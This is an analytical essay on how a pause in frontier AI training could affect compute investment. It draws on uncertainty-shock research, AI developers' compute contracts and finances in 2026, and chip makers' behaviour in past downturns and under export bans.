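Whole economies show a similar pattern of waiting when uncertainty jumps. Bloom (2009), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, identified 17 occasions between 1962 and 2008 when US stock market volatility rose sharply, including the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11, 2001. Using monthly data and controlling for the level of share prices, Bloom estimated that industrial production fell by about 1 percent within four months of such a shock, recovered by about the seventh month, and then rose above its trend for a time.

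To explain this, Bloom built a model in which firms lose money if they hire a worker or buy a machine and soon reverse the decision. Each firm has a band of inaction like the one in Dixit's model, and greater uncertainty widens it. In the simulation, uncertainty doubles and then fades, with half of the increase gone after two months. Most firms immediately stop hiring and investing. Employment drops for several months because firms don't replace workers who leave, and then firms catch up on the hiring and investment they put off.

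It would take large financial incentives to overcome the freeze in investment and hiring. In the model, interest rates would have to fall by 7 percentage points while uncertainty was high for firms to keep investing as readily as before, and wages would have to fall by 25 percent for them to keep hiring. Modest government subsidies to preserve chip production during a pause would probably have little effect in the first months.

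In Bloom's simulation, firms make up for lost time, but this only brings employment back to its trend, so the rebound supports the overhang argument less than it first seems to. Employment rises above trend for a separate reason. Many firms are just short of the point where they would hire, so when business conditions become more volatile, good luck leads a firm to hire while equally bad luck leads it to do nothing. Delayed chip orders might all arrive at once when a pause ended, but on this account they would only fill the gap left by the delay.

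Bloom's uncertainty shocks also faded within months. A pause would raise uncertainty and lower expected demand, and lower demand does not produce a quick rebound. Bloom compares the uncertainty shocks with a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates, after which production fell more slowly, by up to 0.7 percent, and stayed low for much of the next two years. The more firms believe that demand for AI chips has permanently disappeared, the less a pause will resemble the short freeze after September 11.

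It is also hard to tell how much of a slump uncertainty causes, because slumps create uncertainty too. In *Really Uncertain Business Cycles*, Bloom, Floetotto and colleagues (2012) confirm that uncertainty rises sharply in recessions, but they conclude from a fuller model of the economy that shocks to uncertainty can still cause output to fall.

### Known, unknown and extended

For the owner of the illustrative cluster, a pause of known length is quite different from one that only lasts that long on average.

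| Length of the pause | Value of holding if the length is known | Value of holding if only the average is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $546 million | $588 million |
| 2 years | $296 million | $400 million |
| 4 years | −$16 million | $175 million |

Holding chips is worth more when the owner doesn't know the end date. The pause may end next month, while the chips are still nearly new, and that chance adds more value than the risk of a long pause takes away, because old chips have little value left to lose. An owner who knows the date holds only if the pause will last less than about a year and a half.

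A known end date makes it easier to build new capacity, though, because chip makers and developers can schedule new processors and data centers to be ready just as the limit lifts. In a pause of exactly three years, owners might therefore sell their old clusters at the beginning and place large orders toward the end. Little capacity would sit idle in between, but total capacity could jump sharply afterward.

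Owners also learn about an open-ended pause from how long it has already lasted. If no negotiations are coming, the earlier owner who thinks λ is either 1 or 0.25 at first expects to wait 2.5 years. If the pause is still on after a year, λ is more likely to be 0.25, and the expected remaining wait rises to 3 years. The owner's best plan is to hold for a little over a year, then sell if the pause is still on. Clusters might therefore stay in place through the first year of such a pause, then come onto the market together in the second and start the fire sale.

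In the third case, a government announces a one-year pause and then extends it a year at a time. An owner who believes each announcement expects the pause to end within a year, so holding looks better than selling at the start of each of the first five years. At the start of the sixth, after spending $300 million on idling, the owner sells for $89 million. In present value, the owner has lost $182 million, whereas selling on the first day would have brought in $400 million. If the government had announced a five-year pause at the outset, the owner would have sold immediately.

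Real owners would stop believing the announcements sooner than that. Even so, repeated extensions would probably keep old clusters standing longer than a single long pause would. They would also discourage new clusters, because it would always seem sensible to wait for the next decision before ordering. Bloom finds that permanently high uncertainty widens the band of inaction more than a temporary rise does. The only lasting rise Bloom found was in the Great Depression, when stock-market volatility averaged 130 percent of its September 11 level for four years.

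Long debate can have the same effect as an extension. In November 2001, the Federal Reserve's policy committee named Congress's ongoing debate over tax incentives meant to encourage investment as a key uncertainty in the investment outlook. Bloom suggests that a government may sometimes do better to decide quickly, and occasionally make the wrong decision, than to deliberate while firms wait.

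## The AI build-out of 2026 and the autumn talk of a slowdown

The largest buyers of accelerators are cloud companies, which own data centers and rent computing power to others. Analysts call the biggest of them, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that hyperscalers' capital spending (on long-lived equipment and buildings) had quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That is growth of more than 50 percent a year, somewhat slower than the 70 percent a year that the AI 2027 forecast of world compute implies.

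### Where the money comes from

Hyperscalers can pay for much of their building out of profits from other businesses, and their customers have promised them much future income. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division had about $578 billion in signed but undelivered orders on September 30, 2026. Amazon had also signed $165 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Such leases work much like borrowing, because the company owes fixed payments for years. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the processors it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned.

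AI developers depend more on outside money. OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of about −122 percent, according to unaudited figures from The Information cited in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That is an operating loss of about $7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand in October. In a long pause, OpenAI would need new investors much sooner than Anthropic would.

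Some of Anthropic's money comes from the companies that sell it computing power. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that in 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, while Amazon bought about $5 billion and may add up to $15 billion. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to the company. The chip company Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and offers to finance up to $42 billion of the rent, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

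A pause could cut off some of this supplier financing just when Anthropic needed it. Google can defer the part of its money tied to revenue targets, and Amazon releases its money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. If Anthropic stopped expanding, it might never reach the next milestone.

### How much compute goes to research

How much a training pause would cut chip orders depends on how developers divide their compute between research and serving customers. The best recent figures come from the prospectus (S-1) that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of that went to research and development, and less than a third went to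 serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would be 27 percent of the total compute bill. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research compute alone, which is more than the whole bill, so that figure probably includes other research costs.

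Other estimates also show research and training taking the larger share:

| Developer and period | Research and training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 69% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than two thirds | less than a third |

The first three rows come from Epoch AI, which relied largely on press reports. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than ten times that of a year earlier, but the company used a smaller share of its compute to serve customers than in 2025. Growing sales therefore do not necessarily lead a developer to use most of its compute for running finished models.

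Even within research, a limit on the largest training runs would leave much of the demand unaffected. Developers run many smaller experiments before and between the final runs that produce released models. Epoch AI compared research budgets with the cost of final runs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that the final runs took a minority of the compute.

Frontier developers use only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the total at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. If all five devoted the same share of their compute to research and training as OpenAI did, that work used less than 30 percent of the world total.

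That share understates how much chip makers depend on frontier research, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the rest of the market. In the earlier example, the world's stock of compute would grow from 100 to 225 in a year, and fabs would have to deliver 150, including replacements. Suppose the five developers use 40 of the 100 and would triple that to 120, with research taking 60 percent of their compute throughout. Their research would then use 24 at the start of the year and 72 at the end.

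If a pause stopped all of this research, other users would still want a stock of 153 by the end of the year. The old stock, after losses, would supply 75 of that, including the chips that researchers no longer needed. Fabs would have to deliver only the other 78, about half of what they would have sold without the pause, even though the research had used only a quarter of the stock and the total stock would still grow by half. In the second year there would be no more research chips to reuse, and orders would recover if other demand kept doubling.

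The assumption that it would keep doubling is the weakest part of this calculation, but conditions in 2026 lend that assumption some support. Epoch AI estimated in June that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, was growing much faster than the world's capacity for inference. However, some of that demand comes from customers who expect the models to keep improving, and it might grow more slowly once the models stopped improving.

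### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Press totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion, mainly because they count different contracts at different dates. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) reports an early figure of $518 billion, from a draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the latest figure, $900.9 billion, from an amendment of November 10.

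| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud computing purchases, including the maximum under cancelable deals |
| $518 billion | KSL | Deals with six partners in the September draft, including Broadcom's leases |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 or 2027, plus later capacity on Google's TPU chips |
| up to $750 billion | Kahn | The $475 billion plus leased chips |
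| roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | All commitments in the October filing, as a rounded estimate |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase and lease obligations in the November 10 amendment |

Forlini treats the $417 billion as one deal signed on the last day of 2025, but it is almost certainly the sum of many deals, because it involves various providers and periods of one to 20 years. Anthropic has also agreed to take more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Its table of obligations excludes this commitment, which would raise the total from $900.9 billion to more than $1 trillion.

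How much of this total Anthropic would still owe during a pause depends on which agreements are take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays a minimum whether or not it uses what it has bought. Sean reports that, as of the November 2 amendment, Anthropic owed minimums of $121.3 billion to Google through July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon through April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft through mid-2033. If it buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, although it can also drop blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

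Broadcom's leases, worth $161.2 billion, are about as rigid, since neither side can cancel except after a default. The leases and the three cloud minimums add up to $437 billion, nearly half of the latest total. In the September draft, the corresponding four commitments made up 80 percent of the $518 billion, the same share that Anthropic described as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

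Anthropic can get out of its agreements with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI much more easily. These cover up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity through 2029. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, it would pay roughly $20 billion from December onward and would not owe the rest of the $120.5 billion.

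Short-term compute deals cost Anthropic $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That was about half of its compute bill. Anthropic told investors that this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, so it would have a strong reason to drop the short-term deals first if it needed less compute.

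The long contracts also give suppliers a reason to keep building during a pause, because they are paid only as they deliver capacity and would lose the payments for any data center they left half-finished. A training cap would not excuse Anthropic from paying, because the company could still lawfully use the capacity to serve customers. A government order to switch off the data centers might excuse it, because courts sometimes release both sides from a contract that has become illegal to perform.

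### Could Anthropic keep paying?

A contract protects suppliers only as long as the customer can pay. Of the $900.9 billion, $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. After those 12 months, payments average about $117 billion a year through 2030.

Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. In November it sold shares to the public for $93.5 billion and planned a concurrent private sale of $26 billion, which would bring its cash and short-term investments to about $251 billion before fees. In the third quarter, its revenue was $17.0 billion and its costs, apart from compute and a non-cash charge for donations, were about $5.7 billion. If revenue and these other costs stayed at that level and Anthropic paid every commitment in full, the money would run out around the end of 2030.

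It would last about two years with no revenue, as in a shutdown of the data centers. Both estimates are rough, and dropping the cancelable deals would lengthen them. They suggest that Anthropic's contracts could support new construction for several years under a training cap, while a shutdown could turn many of those contracts into claims against a company with no income.

However, revenue might fall during a pause. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, the company had only about $10.8 billion in contracted future sales. It has tried to move large customers to multi-year minimums in exchange for lower prices, which would shift some of the risk of a pause to them.

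Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still meet its obligations if demand falls short. A binding pause could easily be worse than that scenario, because it would affect demand, financing and the quality of future models at once.

### The sell-off of September 14

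On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Amodei called for stronger safety measures and a slowdown in developing new models, after alarming demonstrations of what AI could do in cyberattacks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and other AI leaders quickly agreed. On the following Monday morning, investors sold the companies that supply the build-out and bought several of those that pay for it. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, gives these price changes:

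| Company or index | Change on the morning of September 14 |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index | almost −6% |
| Intel, AMD and Marvell | −5% to −6% |
| Nvidia | more than −3% |
| Amazon | about −1.6% |
| Meta | about +1.4% |
| Microsoft | +1.6% |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | almost +2% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, argued that if AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google must keep building data centers to meet demand. If progress slows, he said, they can all stop building and "digest what they have". Their revenue would keep rising while their capital spending fell, leaving them with more cash. Amazon did something similar with its warehouses after the pandemic, when it cut construction but kept using what it had built.

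Luria's prediction fits the price changes, but it understates how hard stopping would be. Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already sold capacity they had not yet delivered, and the shortage of inference capacity suggests they could have sold more. Hyperscalers can freely cancel plans that have no customers, but for the rest they would have to weigh the savings against the contract income they would lose.

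Another analyst, Dan Ives, expected spending to hold up because software companies, Meta and other model developers could use a slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up. China wasn't slowing down either, and the Chinese developer Z.ai had raised another $5 billion that weekend. This is a good argument about a voluntary slowdown by two companies, but it is weaker under a binding pause. Rivals could then catch up with the best existing models but not pass them, and they might spend less once they had caught up.

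Luria also doubted that anybody was really slowing down, because no lab had announced a moratorium on training. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has suggested that the labs' alarm about cyberattacks is also a sales pitch. Nvidia has a commercial interest in continued spending.

Investors had other bad news that Monday besides the talk of a slowdown. Oil rose above $108 a barrel as the Houthis stepped up their campaign in the Middle East, the yield on 10-year US government bonds touched 5 percent, and investors increasingly expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Rising rates usually hurt technology shares, but they alone don't explain why Alphabet and Microsoft went up. But Intel fell further than Nvidia, although Nvidia sells far more chips for frontier training, so some investors were probably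 selling chip makers in general.

Even if the slowdown debate caused the whole fall in the semiconductor index, the fall would imply only a modest change in expectations. If investors thought a binding pause would halve chip makers' value, a 6 percent fall would correspond to a 12-percentage-point rise in the probability they gave it. The prices also came from a single morning and reflected investors' guesses about what buyers would do.

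### Spending plans after the call

Anthropic kept adding to its commitments after Amodei's call. Its minimum commitment to Google rose from $114.5 billion in the October 26 filing to $121.3 billion a week later, and its total obligations grew from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion between the two November amendments. Between the draft that Reuters had seen and the October filing, the Microsoft minimum rose from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion and the maximum for Musk's company rose from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion, although some of these increases may date from before the call.

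Ordering more capacity while wanting a slowdown is less contradictory than it looks, because a company's orders reflect what it expects, which may differ from what it wants. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. A company that wants a slowdown but does not expect one soon still has to secure capacity years ahead, and it loses customers to competitors if it orders too little.

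Investors were just as willing to pay for expansion. Anthropic first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83, including extra shares the underwriters had an option to buy. The SEC's *Form 4* (2026) for Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, records sales on November 27 at average prices of about $90 and $92.

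These investors had read a prospectus that warned of Anthropic's dependence on compute. The November 2 amendment added that AI might soon speed up the company's research enough to meet a threshold in its safety policy. The investors' confidence shows that two months of debate had not scared them away from AI. It is poor evidence of what they would do in a pause, because many presumably thought a pause unlikely. Suppliers' shares also responded to news of orders as usual. Broadcom rose 3 percent on October 26, when the first public filing revealed how much business it had with Anthropic.

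### OpenAI's short training pauses

OpenAI briefly stopped some of its training in August 2026 and again from September to October. A two-week pause is too short to show whether capacity builds up or wastes away. If OpenAI divides its compute as it did in 2025, leaving every research chip idle for two weeks would waste about 2.3 percent of its compute for the year. The loss would be smaller if it moved some of those chips to serving customers or to safety work.

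A two-week halt would hardly affect chip orders. Chips that arrive during it were ordered long before, and a company that expects to resume within the month has no reason to cancel the next delivery or let its researchers go. In the model of the idle cluster, even an owner who expected to wait a year would keep the chips. A longer pause would force decisions such as whether to renew a lease, replace worn-out chips or pay for another data center. Anthropic would face the first of these decisions within months, when it could give SpaceXAI notice, but its minimum payments to Amazon continue until 2036.

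## Chip makers' spending when demand fell, from 2001 to the 2025 China export ban

A cloud company that cancels an order receives fewer chips within months, but a chip maker that cancels a factory reduces the supply for every buyer years later. The most important factories for AI belong to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips other companies design, including nearly all leading accelerators. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Chip makers have been through four worldwide slumps since 2000, and in April 2025 a government order closed a large market to Nvidia almost overnight.

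### How a fab is built and where a project can stop

To build a factory, a chip maker first secures land, permits, electricity and water. Builders then put up the shell and the clean room, a hall where filtered air keeps dust from ruining the chips. Engineers install and calibrate hundreds of machines that deposit, pattern, etch and inspect layers of material on silicon discs called wafers. The most expensive, the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines of the Dutch company ASML, cost around $200 million or more each. The engineers run test wafers, then raise output as the share of working chips improves.

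| Stage | Rough length | What the company has if it stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Land, permits, power and water | A year or more | A site that it can use or sell later |
| Shell and clean room | About two years | An empty building, for perhaps a fifth to a third of the full cost |
| Ordering machines | A year or more, partly during construction | Possible cancellation fees, but no machines |
| Installing machines | Six months to a year | Most of the full cost spent, on machines that lose value |
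| Raising output | About a year | A working fab with high fixed costs and few sales |

TSMC had projects at nearly every stage of development at its Arizona site in January 2026, according to its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The first fab had been in high-volume production since late 2024, more than three years after construction began. The second fab's building was finished, and TSMC planned to install the machines during 2026 and start high-volume production in the second half of 2027. TSMC had started building the third fab, was applying for permits for the fourth, and had just bought more land nearby.

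Chip makers can stop a factory project already under way most cheaply after the shell is complete and before the machines arrive. A shell lasts for decades and suits several generations of equipment, so some chip makers build shells early and equip them when demand appears. Because machines make up most of the cost, spending can collapse while the building sites still look busy.

Chips would keep arriving for several months after the last order, because an advanced wafer spends about three months in the fab, and packaging and testing add more time. Fabs already receiving machines would probably still open, because their owners would have spent most of the money.

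### Four slumps

The table uses annual figures from two industry bodies, World Semiconductor Trade Statistics for chips and SEMI for manufacturing equipment. It measures each fall from the highest year to the lowest.

| Slump | Fall in chip sales | Fall in equipment sales | Chip sales passed old peak | Equipment sales passed old peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 32% | 59%, over two years | 2004 | 2017 |
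| 2008–09 | 11% | 63%, over two years | 2010 | 2011 |
| 2019 | 12% | 7% | 2021 | 2020 |
| 2022–23 | 8% | 1% | 2024 | 2024 |

The first slump followed the collapse of the internet and telecommunications boom. Early in 2001, many executives forecast a recovery by the second half of the year, but chip sales barely grew in 2002, and equipment sales dropped another 30 percent. Spending reached its low a year after chip sales did.

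In 2008, investment fell before chip sales did. Memory makers had built too much capacity, so equipment sales fell by almost a third that year, while chip sales fell by only 3 percent. The financial crisis then turned the memory glut into a general slump. The lag between sales and investment varies because chip makers respond to the sales they expect, and they sometimes see a glut coming.

Equipment sales fell so far in these two slumps because chip makers buy most machines to expand. An industry that has been growing by 10 percent a year and losing 5 percent to wear buys enough machines each year to equal about 15 percent of its capacity, so it can cut orders by two thirds before its capacity shrinks. Orders fell by roughly that much after 2000 and again after 2007. Existing fabs were affected much less, though total capacity shrank slightly in 2009 as companies closed older plants.

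Chip sales doubled between 2000 and 2017, even though equipment sales did not pass their 2000 level until 2017. The boom had inflated equipment sales in 2000, and chip makers later got more from each machine by using larger wafers. Output of computing power could likewise rise after a pause despite low investment, at least for a time.

The last two slumps, in 2019 and 2023, were milder for equipment makers. In 2019 memory makers cut back, but makers of advanced processors invested more. In 2023 equipment sales to Chinese companies rose by almost 30 percent, to about $37 billion, partly because the companies feared tighter export controls, while sales to the rest of the world fell by about 12 percent. A pause could set off the same kind of buying if it looked likely to end in restrictions on chip-making machines.

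### Memory makers cut first

Memory chips from different companies are nearly interchangeable, so a small surplus can push the price below the cost of production. In 2019 memory sales fell by about a third, while sales of all other chips hardly fell. When demand drops, memory makers cut spending immediately. In October 2022 SK Hynix said it would cut its 2023 investment by more than half. Micron cut its spending from about $12 billion to less than $8 billion, ran fewer wafers through its fabs and reduced its workforce by about 15 percent.

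A contract manufacturer such as TSMC has more warning, because its customers design each chip for a particular process. TSMC says it now works with them at least two to three years ahead. Contract manufacturers' cuts are smaller but can last longer. TSMC's capital spending fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to $30 billion in 2023, when its sales fell by 9 percent. It slipped again to $29.8 billion in 2024, although sales rose by about 30 percent that year as orders for AI chips grew. Spending did not pass its 2022 level until 2025, when it reached $40.9 billion.

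Capacity that TSMC ordered in 2023 and 2024 would have come into use around 2025 and 2026, so the weak market for phones and computers in 2023 probably worsened the later shortage of AI chips.

An accelerator needs both kinds of product, so the scarcer one limits how many accelerators Nvidia can sell. After a pause, that could well be memory. Memory makers can switch much of their HBM production to ordinary memory, which preserves the fabs, but the equipment for stacking and testing HBM has fewer other uses.

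### Spending through the slump

TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2009 was less than half that of a year earlier. The company had cut its budget and dismissed several hundred employees. In June its founder, Morris Chang, returned as chief executive at 77, offered the dismissed workers their jobs back, and soon raised that year's spending plan from about $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion. TSMC ended up spending $2.7 billion in 2009, up from $1.9 billion in 2008, and spent $5.9 billion in 2010. The new capacity was ready when smartphone makers began ordering advanced processors in very large numbers.

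The decision was less risky than it sounds, because TSMC's quarterly sales had nearly doubled from their low by the time Chang raised the budget in July. In October 2019, another bad year for the industry, TSMC raised its planned spending for the year from $10–11 billion to $14–15 billion, but its customers were already asking for more advanced chips for 5G phones. In both years, TSMC raised spending during an industry downturn when it could see demand for its own chips. During a binding pause, it would not see that demand unless customers were buying chips for inference or other products.

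Samsung has taken larger risks by continuing to invest during downturns. In the mid-1980s memory prices collapsed and Intel left the main memory business, but Samsung kept building production lines at a loss and was ready when prices recovered in 1988. It belonged to a conglomerate with profits from other businesses. Moel and Tufano found that owners of several gold mines were similarly slower to close any one of them. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won, but the company kept its total capital spending at the previous year's level of about 53 trillion won.

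This time the reward was smaller. SK Hynix had cut its budget far more deeply, but it had better HBM and won most of Nvidia's orders. A company can get more from modest spending on the right product than from heavy spending on general capacity. This is one reason total spending in a pause would be a poor guide to what developers could do afterward.

### Empty buildings

In January 2014, Intel announced that it would leave Fab 42, a large fab building it had finished in Chandler, Arizona, without machines because sales of personal computers had weakened. It decided to complete the fab in February 2017 and had it running in 2020. Already having the building saved Intel about two years of construction, but production still began roughly three years after the decision.

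Texas Instruments benefited more from waiting. It finished a factory shell in Richardson, Texas, in 2006 and left it empty. After the German memory maker Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, Texas Instruments bought machines from its Virginia plant for about $170 million, a small part of their original cost, and was shipping chips from Richardson the following year. A buyer with cash and an empty building could do the same after a pause, but only if another company's failure put suitable machines on the market. Otherwise it would have to wait for equipment makers, which would have cut their own staff and suppliers during the pause.

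More recent delays have been longer. In January 2022 Intel announced two fabs in Ohio, with production due in 2025, but in February 2025 it postponed the first to 2030 or 2031. It canceled a planned fab in Germany in July 2025. Intel was short of customers and cash while TSMC had plenty of both, so these delays mostly reflect Intel's own problems. Samsung's case is closer to a response to the market. It stopped building its fifth fab at Pyeongtaek in South Korea in early 2024 and resumed in November 2025, when memory was scarce. The stop lasted less than two years and came early in construction, so Samsung still expected to need more than two years of work before production began in 2028.

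### New generations kept arriving

During these slumps chip makers bought fewer machines, but they rarely postponed the next manufacturing process. In February 2009, near the bottom of the financial crisis, Intel announced that it would invest $7 billion in its new 32-nanometer process, and sold the first chips about a year later, as planned. (Newer processes have smaller nanometer numbers, though the numbers no longer measure any part of the chip.) TSMC began volume production at 5 nanometers in 2020, just after one slump, and at 3 nanometers in December 2022, in the middle of another. Intel's worst delay, about three years for its 10-nanometer process, had technical causes and occurred mostly during a boom.

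The relatively low cost of research and development helps to explain this. Over the five years to 2025, TSMC spent $167 billion on plant and equipment and $30 billion on research and development, or about 15 percent of the total. A company can save far more by delaying equipment purchases than by dismissing the engineers who give it a lead over its competitors.

A change is easier to postpone when all companies must make it together. Chip makers and equipment suppliers had planned to move to 300-millimeter wafers in the late 1990s, but after the 1998 slump nobody wanted to pay for the first machines, and most of the move happened several years late.

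The next few generations of chip manufacturing processes are already far along. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a process, building the capacity and raising output now takes five to seven years. A14, the process after 2 nanometers, is due to enter volume production in 2028, and two variants are due in 2029. Both phone makers and AI companies want A14, so TSMC would have customers for the first wafers even if AI orders fell sharply.

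A pause that began in 2026 would therefore probably not stop chips from improving before the end of the decade, but it could easily reduce how many of the newest chips are made. According to TSMC, the equipment for a given monthly output costs substantially more at 2 nanometers than at 3, and will cost more again at A14. TSMC could introduce A14 on time with a few production lines for phones and put off the rest. After a pause, developers might then find much better chips on sale but have to wait years for enough of them.

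### The H20 order

Customers chose to buy less in each of these slumps, but Chinese customers still wanted Nvidia's H20 when the US government stopped its sale. The H20 was a cut-down version of Nvidia's Hopper chips, designed to stay within earlier US limits on exports to China. It had about 15 percent of the H100's computing speed, but its large, fast memory suited it to running trained models.

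On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China, and a few days later said the rule would last indefinitely. In its results for that quarter, published in May, NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. Without the rule, the H20 would have made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue in each of the two quarters.

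Nvidia also took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and supplies it had promised to buy. Nvidia bore this loss, while its manufacturers were still entitled to payment. It had first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion but found it could reuse some of the materials. It later sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. Most of the stock was harder to sell, because buyers who had a choice could order better chips.

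Other customers took over the factory capacity within weeks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in July 2025 that the company had given up its reserved production at TSMC, that TSMC had switched those lines to other customers, and that making new H20s from scratch could take nine months. By then the government had promised to grant licenses, only three months after imposing the rule indefinitely. Restarting production could therefore take three times as long as the halt had lasted, even though no factory had closed and the expertise to make the chip remained.

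### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the US government agreed to the sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials, who questioned the chip's security, then discouraged companies from buying it. On Nvidia's earnings call that November, finance chief Colette Kress said large orders had "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and growing competition within China (reproduced in climateerinvest, 2025).

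The next attempt concerned the H200, a much stronger Hopper chip. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), the United States began to consider H200 exports case by case in January 2026, with a 25 percent tariff, and approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. Beijing then restricted the imports. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported that deliveries were still negligible in July, even though more buyers had licenses. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

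Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended October 25, 2026. On November 17 Kress, by then the interim chief executive, said that shipments had stopped. She did not say why, or whether they would resume. Nvidia also left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

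AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were meanwhile sitting unused in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so the stock was equivalent to roughly 600,000 H100s. By Barnett's estimate of what a frontier training run takes, permission from one government could release enough chips for several runs at once, though the buyers would still need data centers and power for them. This is the closest example in the record to a physical overhang, but the chips are becoming outdated because Nvidia has released two newer generations since Hopper.

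The reversals also show that lifting a limit may not restore demand. The US order lasted three months in its strict form, but it persuaded Beijing that American supply was unreliable, and Beijing refused the chips when Washington relented.

### What Chinese chip makers did

Chinese AI companies needed replacement chips, and their government wanted those chips to be Chinese. The chip designer Cambricon had revenue of about 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, more than 40 times as much as a year earlier. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese manufacturers planned to triple the country's output of AI processors in 2026, with new fabs dedicated to Huawei chips. By August 2026 James was describing domestic chips as having taken over the Chinese market.

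The H20 ban sped up an expansion already under way. Chinese companies had been buying foreign chipmaking machines in large numbers since the United States first restricted their access to chips and equipment in 2022. Those restrictions still kept out ASML's most advanced lithography machines, and HBM remained scarce, so Chinese fabs could not fully replace what Nvidia would have sold. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), says Beijing would rather create demand for its own industry than keep relying on better American hardware. Beijing accepted less computing power in 2026 in the hope of having more later.

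Some Chinese demand moved abroad. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, some of it possibly in data centers outside China. On November 16, 2026, the US government issued rules to stop foreign data centers from serving Chinese customers with advanced American chips. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rules could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-center revenue in the following year. That is about 9.5 to 13.4 percent of Nvidia's total sales at the latest quarterly rate, somewhat less than the H20's 15 percent.

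### One closed market and a worldwide pause

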